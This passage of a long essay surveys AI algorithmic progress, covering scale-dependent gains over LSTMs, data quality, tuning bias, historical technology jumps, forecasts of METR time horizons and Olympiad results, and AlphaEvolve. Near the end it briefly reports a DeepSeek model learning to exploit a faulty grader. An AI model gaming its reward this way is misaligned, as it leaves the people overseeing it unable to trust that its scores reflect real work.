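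| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88%. The remaining 2.6 is mostly the borrowed estimate for mixture-of-experts designs.

The study's weakness is that its conclusion extrapolates far beyond its experiments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer run needed about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure is some 65,000 times higher. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the curves held to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study, the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues, gives 6,930, and a still earlier version gave more than 20,000 at a somewhat higher level of compute.

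The two changes' share of the gain has been much steadier than the total gain. It is close to 90% in the abstract, and the two changes still made up most of the gain in the tests with different exponents. The growth of the transformer's advantage is also visible without extrapolating far. On the fitted curves, the transformer is 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

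It is less certain that the comparison was fair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. But all their models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers tend to do better on longer passages, so the experiments may also have understated the transformer's advantage.

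### Why a large improvement can look small when it is new

On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and kept growing as developers trained larger models. This is consistent with the transformer's modest early lead in translation and its much larger effects later.

Economists usually write capability as *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and find *A* by dividing capability by compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show how this can mislead people. The model is an extreme alternative in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*.

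Suppose *A* is already 1,000. With *T* = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. If compute rises to 100, capability becomes 100 × 100 = 10,000. Someone using the standard formula would calculate that *A* had risen from 10 to 100 and report a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody had improved them.

Something like this may have happened with the 22,000 figure. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. If mixture-of-experts transformers get larger with no change in design, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but does not grow compared with ordinary transformers.

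The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain over ordinary transformers at 10^22 FLOP, and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain increases with compute. If that is right, the 88% figure is too low.

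Scale-dependent methods are hard to recognise early. A researcher with a small budget may measure a gain of 1.2 and move on, or find that the new method does worse. Larger training runs make the good methods more obvious. Forethought remarks that today even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. Many such improvements might go unnoticed without larger runs. This also matters for how far AI systems could speed up AI research by themselves.

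### Is it mostly better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Anson Ho, a lead author on the 22,000 estimate, took up this argument in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now spend billions of dollars on heavily processed training text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

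Ho found the argument about model-written text the strongest. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer can use this method to reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it helps less in building the most capable model in the world.

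Patel and Han tested the data argument directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published set of design and training choices, beginning with GPT-2's, and one public text collection. They then trained small models on different combinations of these choices and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better designs and training methods gave 3.7.

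The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would make a gain of about 44 times, but moving from the 2019 model and data to the 2025 model and data gave a gain of only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times per year.

Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply the result directly to the largest models. Filtering helps small models more because they have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large models may do better with a bigger, less selective collection. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favour some kinds of text over others. Many design changes matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, which a small experiment cannot show.

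Patel and Han's result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. They started in 2019, when the transformer was already standard, and Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data. Both groups found that changes to the transformer after its first years saved only a modest amount of compute.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), is less convinced by the data argument. Many of the savings in later copies of GPT-2 came from using data better, for example by training on more text once instead of repeating a smaller collection about ten times. He estimates that better text, with the amount held fixed, gives a gain of a factor of about 2 to 4. He finds the argument more persuasive for specialised benchmarks, such as those in advanced mathematics.

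Ho concluded that data and scale dependence both matter but that neither fully explains the numbers. His best guess for all stages of training was that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he found hard to believe for two models with such similar designs. He also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

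### Byrnes's account of a 600-fold saving

The researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a lower estimate for the learning methods themselves. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he treats the transformer with well-chosen settings as one very important advance and estimates that everything since 2018 has added less than a factor of 10. He multiplies a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach's team studied, and 2 for tricks the team left out.

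He checked this against nanochat, a small language model that Karpathy built to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy reported a cost of $73 for nanochat, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggested this breakdown, to which the last column adds each factor's share of the total logarithm:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
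|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Software better fitted to the chips and training setup | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the total comes from reported costs. Byrnes chose the four factors to show that his account could fit it, and he says he has no experience training language models. Other ways of dividing the total would fit just as well. Still, the exercise shows how people can overstate algorithmic progress by attributing the whole fall in price to better algorithms.

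His estimate also leaves out advances that are hard to express as saved compute, such as training on human feedback, reasoning models, and methods that let a model handle very long texts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate from another analysis that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. Estimates based only on text prediction therefore miss one of the largest recent changes.

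### Many small gains and a few large ones

Amodei, who works at a large developer, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that such companies regularly find what he calls compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and very occasionally of about 10. He guessed that together they were reducing the cost of a given ability about fourfold each year.

Thirteen gains of 1.2x produce slightly more improvement than one gain of 10x, if their effects multiply. So on Amodei's description, many small advances could matter as much as a rare large one. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show why the gains may not simply multiply.

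Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, suggest that small gains are common. Entrants try to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible without changing the data. Gundlach found that most records in the medium-sized division improved only modestly on the previous one. Over 2019 to 2026, the total gain came to about 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. That total is far more than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for model designs from 2019 to 2025. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only for this model and target, and one of the competition's founders has said that some of its methods are unlikely to work at larger scales.

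Byrnes doubts Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, which would compound to a gain of about 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, problems connecting them might reduce the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But it has also counted the new chips at full value in its compute growth, so it counts the same improvement twice.

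Amodei may also have meant only that progress had recently reached a fourfold rate. Unlike Byrnes, he knows what his company has found, but Anthropic has not published the multipliers, so outsiders cannot check his figure. The figure includes both new methods and more efficient ways of running a model on the same chips.

### When older methods get the same tuning

The measured gain from a new method depends on how well researchers tune the older methods they compare it with. In 2019 and 2020, several groups repeated comparisons under equal conditions and found that some apparent progress disappeared, as *Science* magazine reported in May 2020. One group examined seven neural networks for recommending films and other products. Six of them failed to beat much simpler methods from years earlier once the group tuned those methods properly, according to Slashdot's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some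 AI Fields Are Not Real* (2020), which quotes the *Science* article.

Kevin Musgrave at Cornell compared a dozen loss functions, the formulas that define what a network tries to minimise, on an image-search task. Under equal conditions, accuracy had not improved since 2006. Knight's *Some advances in AI have been exaggerated* describes two more cases. A review of search-engine methods found that the best result dated from 2009. Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT tried to compare 81 methods for pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network, and could not tell from the papers which was best.

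The computer scientist Zico Kolter told *Science* that researchers have more reason to invent an algorithm and tune it than to tune an old one, because work on an old one is harder to publish. When researchers spend much more time tuning a new method than the old one it is compared with, the gain they report will often come from the tuning.

These fields still made some progress. Some tricks from the newer papers also improved the older methods, so the useful part of a new system was sometimes a small addition that researchers could reuse elsewhere. The studies covered only a few specialised fields, and none tested the transformer.

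The same problem affects recent work on language models. For years, researchers thought plain SGD was much worse than the Adam family of optimisers for training transformers. A 2025 study found that the gap became very small with the right settings. When Gundlach and colleagues followed its recommendations, AdamW was still 1.67 times as efficient as SGD, and the SGD runs were less stable. The LSTM in their main comparison was also sensitive to its settings. Earlier researchers had recommended dropout for LSTMs, but turning it off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

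### What the measurements mean for the three positions

The evidence that progress comes from new techniques is mixed. Most of the new components tested save less than half the compute, and some gains shrink under fair tuning. But the largest measured gain came from a single design change, the removal of recurrence in 2017. If that counts as a new technique, it alone explains most of the efficiency gain in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that future progress will also depend on rare new designs, but one transition is weak evidence for a general rule.

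The evidence favors recombination more if the transformer is mainly a new arrangement of attention and other existing parts, as its history suggests. The ablations also give some evidence that parts work best together. But they are evidence against the idea that dozens of steadily improving methods add up to a jump. Apart from the switch to the transformer, the measured improvements to model designs were mostly small, and data may have improved more than the designs did.

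The evidence most strongly supports the view that progress came from scale. Ho and colleagues credited most of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and later work suggests that much of what they credited to algorithms also depended on larger training runs. But scale was not enough without a suitable method. By one estimate, a developer using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed about 352 times as much compute to match an early transformer. Training compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so closing that gap would have taken about four years of growth.

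Scale dependence also affects when breakthroughs happen. A method whose advantage grows with compute makes the trend steeper, so its full effect may arrive gradually over several years. It produces a jump mainly when a developer suddenly trains a much larger model.

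## How often progress jumps and how well jumps are forecast

The broadest evidence on how often progress jumps comes from the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, including ship size, explosives and chess programs.

### Ten jumps worth more than a century

AI Impacts measures a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate:

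years ahead = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five years, so the new result is 95 years ahead of the trend.

The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but many of them were in trends too short or noisy to extrapolate with confidence. It judged 20 of them robust, meaning that the new result clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century:

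| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
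| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

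Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump that came from a new principle. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight, because they released energy from atomic nuclei.

The transatlantic flight is closer to recombination. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing, so their speed did not count on this measure. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The jump came from the threshold route, because steady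 progress in speed suddenly became visible once aircraft had enough range.

The *Great Eastern* fits the scale position better. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted to build one that large. It lost money for years and never filled its cargo holds.

Large, robust jumps happened about once every thousand years in the average trend, though that figure includes long ancient periods with poor data. They made up about one in 70 new data points but accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

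Even these figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, but it had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, partly by asking the public for suggestions. It therefore treats its rates as a loose upper limit. However, it covered some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

The size of a jump depends on the curve a researcher uses to extend the earlier trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing by a steady percentage. But the growth in the size of British warships had been accelerating, and on a curve that continues this acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

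Neither of the study's two AI trends contained a jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet was only a few years ahead on ImageNet, though the contest had existed for just two years, too short a time to establish a trend. That doesn't mean AlexNet's lead in 2012 was small, because a very large gain may equal only a few years of earlier progress on a measure that is improving quickly.

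Grace also found that trends in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. If AI is similar, scores on narrow tests should jump more often than the overall usefulness of AI systems does.

A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

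### Forerunners that few people remember

Some famous inventions were not jumps because other progress had come just before them. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that this often surprised him while working on the AI Impacts study. Before the laser in 1960, engineers had built very bright lamps, and in the 1940s they made still brighter flashes by setting off explosives in argon gas. Penicillin arrived soon after another drug that doctors called the "magic bullet".

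Korzekwa's examples are better evidence that progress was already fast than that inventors were combining existing parts, because the forerunners were not necessarily components of the later inventions. The laser did not use argon flashes, and penicillin was not made from the earlier drug. A simpler explanation, which Korzekwa also notes, is that technology as a whole was accelerating from about 1700 to 1950, so almost any invention of that period followed unusually fast progress.

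Korzekwa also observes that the first version of a new technology is usually poor. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took about a day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets, and failed within weeks. Later versions often improve quickly. The brightness of the best artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for 15 years after the first laser.

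He offers these patterns as impressions and has not tested them statistically. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

### How large the next record is likely to be

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied the size of improvements in AI directly, using 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They had noticed that in speedrunning, where people try to finish computer games as fast as possible, each new record tends to be a smaller improvement than earlier ones.

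To compare benchmarks, they converted each error rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Cutting an error rate from 20% to 10% is an improvement of 0.81 units, and cutting it from 2% to 1% is an improvement of 0.70. Their model for the size of the *t*th improvement is

ln(improvement) = α + β × ln(*t*) + random variation

For AI benchmarks, the exponent β is about −0.5, so the typical size of the *t*th improvement is proportional to 1/√*t*. The fourth improvement is typically half as large as the first, and the sixteenth is a quarter as large.

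The random variation in the size of improvements determines how often jumps occur. Its standard deviation is about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so 95% of improvements should fall between about one-seventh and seven times the typical size. With the fitted value of 1.08, about 1.6% of improvements, or one in 61, should be at least ten times the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that at most one in fifty are this large.

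At a rate of one in fifty, 1,552 improvements would include about 30 jumps of this size, so they are not rare across a whole field. Someone who follows one benchmark might still never see one, but people who read only about the most striking results would see them regularly.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by predicting the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. Its average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. But they left out "trend breaks", where slow progress suddenly becomes fast, because they had seen too few in the speedrunning records to test a model of them.

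Results from 2026 suggest that this omission matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

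A rise from 1% to 79% is almost six units of log-odds. At the average pace in Erdil and Sevilla's data, that would take about 90 successive improvements, but no benchmark they studied had more than 13. The comparison is rough, because log-odds are very sensitive to scores near zero and ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how efficiently a system plays. Its designers chose games that the models of the time could not play. Even so, a run of improvements this large looks more like a trend break than a single lucky result.

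### Does a weaker version come first?

Erdil and Sevilla connect the frequency of jumps to a long dispute about how suddenly AI will transform the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, says he expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from modest economic effects to overwhelming power with much less warning.

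Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds a system with some remarkable ability, someone will probably have built one that does the same thing a little worse. The weaker system will be slower, less reliable or more expensive, but people will use it if it is at all useful. If many companies are competing and investing heavily, they will already have made most of the easy improvements, so no single company should gain an enormous lead from one discovery.

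Yudkowsky replies that the value of a system can change completely when its last part works. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, whose behaviour changed abruptly even though its builders added uranium gradually. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes an average of *k* others to split. If *k* is below 1, each initial split leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) splits before the reaction dies out, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* passes 1, the reaction grows until something stops it.

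He makes a similar argument from evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, yet only humans built cities and went to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Engineers would be trying to improve that ability, so they would probably find useful intermediate versions that evolution did not produce.

This is largely a disagreement about complementarity. In the earlier example of five parts whose qualities multiply, a system is almost worthless while one part is at 0.01. If that part can be half-finished, someone can build and sell a half-useful system, as Christiano expects. If it either works or doesn't, a useful system can appear before anyone has built a weaker version that people would want.

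Most of the history supports Christiano, since first versions tend to be poor. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Korzekwa explains that because the material was scarce and the project was secret and urgent, engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He expects that a multibillion-dollar government project could likewise make the first version of an important AI ability very powerful. The same may apply to any AI system that is too expensive to build in a crude form first.

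A weaker version of an AI system gives useful warning only if people recognise it and have time to respond. DeepMind's 2014 Go network was public more than a year before AlphaGo's win, but most people who were later surprised had never heard of it. Even if Christiano is right that a weaker version will come first, the public may still be caught off guard.

### Why nobody can name the next jump

Even if breakthroughs come from combining known methods, specialists usually have to build a combination to find out whether it works. DeepSeek's attempt to combine language models with AlphaGo's kind of search looked reasonable beforehand but failed. Korzekwa found that experts often disagreed about basic questions until someone showed a working result. For example, few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

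Competition makes jumps harder to forecast. If most specialists were confident that a combination would produce a large gain, several companies would already be building it. Untried combinations tend to be ones specialists doubt, cannot afford or have not considered.

Small experiments can identify some promising methods cheaply, but they miss improvements that depend on scale, which may look worthless until someone tests them in a large training run.

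Outsiders also lack information that the companies have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. A forecaster who relies on published work may therefore think a component is still weak when a company has already fixed it.

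A forecaster who knew everything about a system's components still could not tell when the system would become useful. Small error rates add up over a long job, so the forecaster would also need to know how many steps the job takes, how often the system can recover from a mistake, and how much failure customers will tolerate.

Some thresholds are known in advance. In 1910, people could tell from a map how far an aircraft had to fly to cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that the jump in speed from intercontinental missiles was also predictable. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cover the shortest route across the Atlantic, far faster than any 1950s aircraft. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have concluded that the first missile to cross would break the speed record by a wide margin. In AI, researchers rarely know how much improvement is needed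 to reach a threshold.

### Forecasting a trend: METR's time horizons

The best-known general trend in AI comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it:

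1. Professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

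In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend for 20 months gives about 7 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

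The old trend would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027, so the models arrived a little over a year early. Growth remained roughly exponential, as forecast, but it was faster than expected, and the estimate was too low by a factor of about four.

This was far from a jump by AI Impacts' standard. A model ten years ahead of the seven-month trend would need 17 extra doublings, enough to turn a one-hour horizon into about 70 years of full-time work. On a trend this fast, a ten-year threshold would miss almost any change that people would consider dramatic, though it makes sense for bridges and ships.

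*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge the speed of progress. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

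Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is much closer to her original forecast than to the revised one. Their tasks are new and harder, so this is an imperfect test of both forecasts. Still, she may have reacted too strongly to one new model, Opus 4.6, whose estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

Some forecasts have overestimated even early progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, projected rapid progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench. In the discussion under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the commenter Aaron Staley noted that the best score in August 2025 was about 75%, while the scenario projected 85% by the end of that month.

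#### How reliable is the trend?

Long horizons are difficult to measure because few test tasks are long enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, so newer, harder ones were needed.

The times people take on the tasks are also uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

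A constant doubling time can hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the length of tasks with their difficulty for 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easy range between about 2023 and early 2025, so part of the acceleration in those years may come from measuring progress by task length. That cannot explain fast growth since then, when horizons were well above 30 minutes.

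Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no good scale at all. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but a point on a benchmark, or a doubling of a time horizon, may represent a large or very small improvement in ability. If so, researchers can say that one model is better than another but not how much better, and any claim about a jump applies only to a particular measure. Such claims can still be useful when people care about the measure itself, such as the cost of a finished job.

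Benchmark trends can also mislead people about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and need less background knowledge. Naam converted scores from a different index into time horizons, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But a gap this large suggests that a forecast that is roughly right for METR's tasks can still be badly wrong for the workplace.

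### Forecasting an event: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students. In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 8.6% among AI specialists and 2.3% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions.

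In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. This was unlikely according to all four forecasts. It was at least twice as probable on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this question. One surprising result does not prove that a forecast of 8% was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen about one time in 12.

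The path to the medal fits Christiano's general view better, because weaker systems came a year earlier. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems.

Those two results also show how much an event forecast can depend on small differences. AI scored one point below the gold cutoff of 29 in 2024 and exactly met the cutoff of 35 in 2025. One more point in 2024 or one fewer in 2025 would have changed when AI first reached a gold-medal score, even though progress in AI would have been almost the same.

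The methods that would succeed were also hard to predict. AlphaProof, which narrowly missed in 2024, combined a language model with AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning and a program that checks formal proofs. The 2025 winners were reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Someone who had studied AlphaProof's result could easily have predicted the medal but named the wrong combination of methods.

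Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to forecast for a different reason. When every model scores close to zero, there is no trend to extend, and it is hard to tell from the scores how far the models have to go. Suppose a game requires ten correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right 60% of the time wins 0.6% of its games, while one that gets each right 97% of the time wins 74%. In March 2026, models far from solving such games could have scored nearly the same as models that were quite close.

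The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize verified a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, while the model scored 70.3% in the standard setup. The same forecast of the best score on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore have been correct or off by about 30 points, depending on which setup the question allowed.

### Are trends easier to forecast than events?

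Statistically, trends should be easier to forecast than individual advances. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and AI will first solve each of them at a random time during the next ten years. The best guess for when AI will solve a particular task is the middle of the period, and that guess will be wrong by 2.5 years on average. But after five years the score will probably be between 40 and 60, because early and late successes mostly cancel out.

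This reasoning fails when one advance solves many tasks at once, as a new training method might. Grace also notes that a broad trend can jump when a narrower one overtakes it. For example, rockets can improve steadily while aircraft hold every record, then take the overall record by a wide margin. Forecasters who track only the overall record won't expect this jump, which they might have predicted by tracking rockets separately.

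The forecasting record for AI moderately supports the view that trends are easier to forecast than individual events. A simple extension of METR's trend from March 2025 was a little over a year late, while most forecasters thought Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely. These are only a few examples, though, and people remember surprising events better than the many predicted breakthroughs that failed to arrive on time. One measurement is enough to check a trend forecast, but it takes dozens of similar questions to check whether events given an 8% chance happen 8% of the time.

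A good trend forecast is also less useful than it appears, because most decisions depend on when particular events will happen. A company wants to know when AI can do a particular job, and a government wants to know when it can help someone carry out a serious attack. To get a date from a trend, they need to know what level of performance the task requires, and they often learn that only after a system has done the task.

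## What changes when AI systems search for combinations themselves

If progress depends mainly on the capacity to test ideas, as in Weitzman's model, then machines that can do the testing should speed up progress. Until recently, people did nearly all the work in AI research of choosing which methods to combine, writing the code and interpreting the results. AI systems now do part of each job. How much this helps depends on the resources each test requires and on whether the systems can do more than rearrange methods that people invented.

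### AlphaEvolve: automatic testing of many small changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, repeatedly rewrites a piece of computer code and keeps the versions that work best. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe the loop that follows:

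1. The system picks some of the better programs from a database.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a change to the code. Because it can see several earlier programs at once, it can carry a trick from one into another.
3. The system runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

A program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that becomes useful later, so AlphaEvolve keeps a varied set of programs, for example by developing several separate populations or saving the best program of each length and complexity.

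Arthur and Polak's simulation of invention also kept any circuit that beat its predecessors, but it wired parts together at random. Felin and Singell objected that theories of recombination leave out whatever narrows a vast number of combinations to a few worth trying. In AlphaEvolve, the language model does much of that narrowing, because it was trained on a great deal of code and so mostly proposes changes that a programmer might consider sensible.

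*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for research, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiled code among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind's own 2025 report gives the gains:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average |
| Matrix multiplication routine for training Gemini models | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
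| Attention routine for transformers on GPUs | 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip | Removed unnecessary parts |

None of these results is a breakthrough. The second shows that a large gain in one component can be a small gain for the whole system. Making the routine 23% faster saved only 1% of the training time, so the routine must have taken up about 5% of that time. But the savings are valuable at Google's scale, and DeepMind said that tuning such routines now took days of automatic experiments instead of months of engineers' work.

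People still have to define success for the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. An evaluator that leaves out a constraint will reward programs that break it, much as DeepSeek's model learned to exploit a faulty grader. With automatic testing, people therefore do less work running experiments and more work specifying them.

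### The nanoGPT speedrun: a dated record of combination

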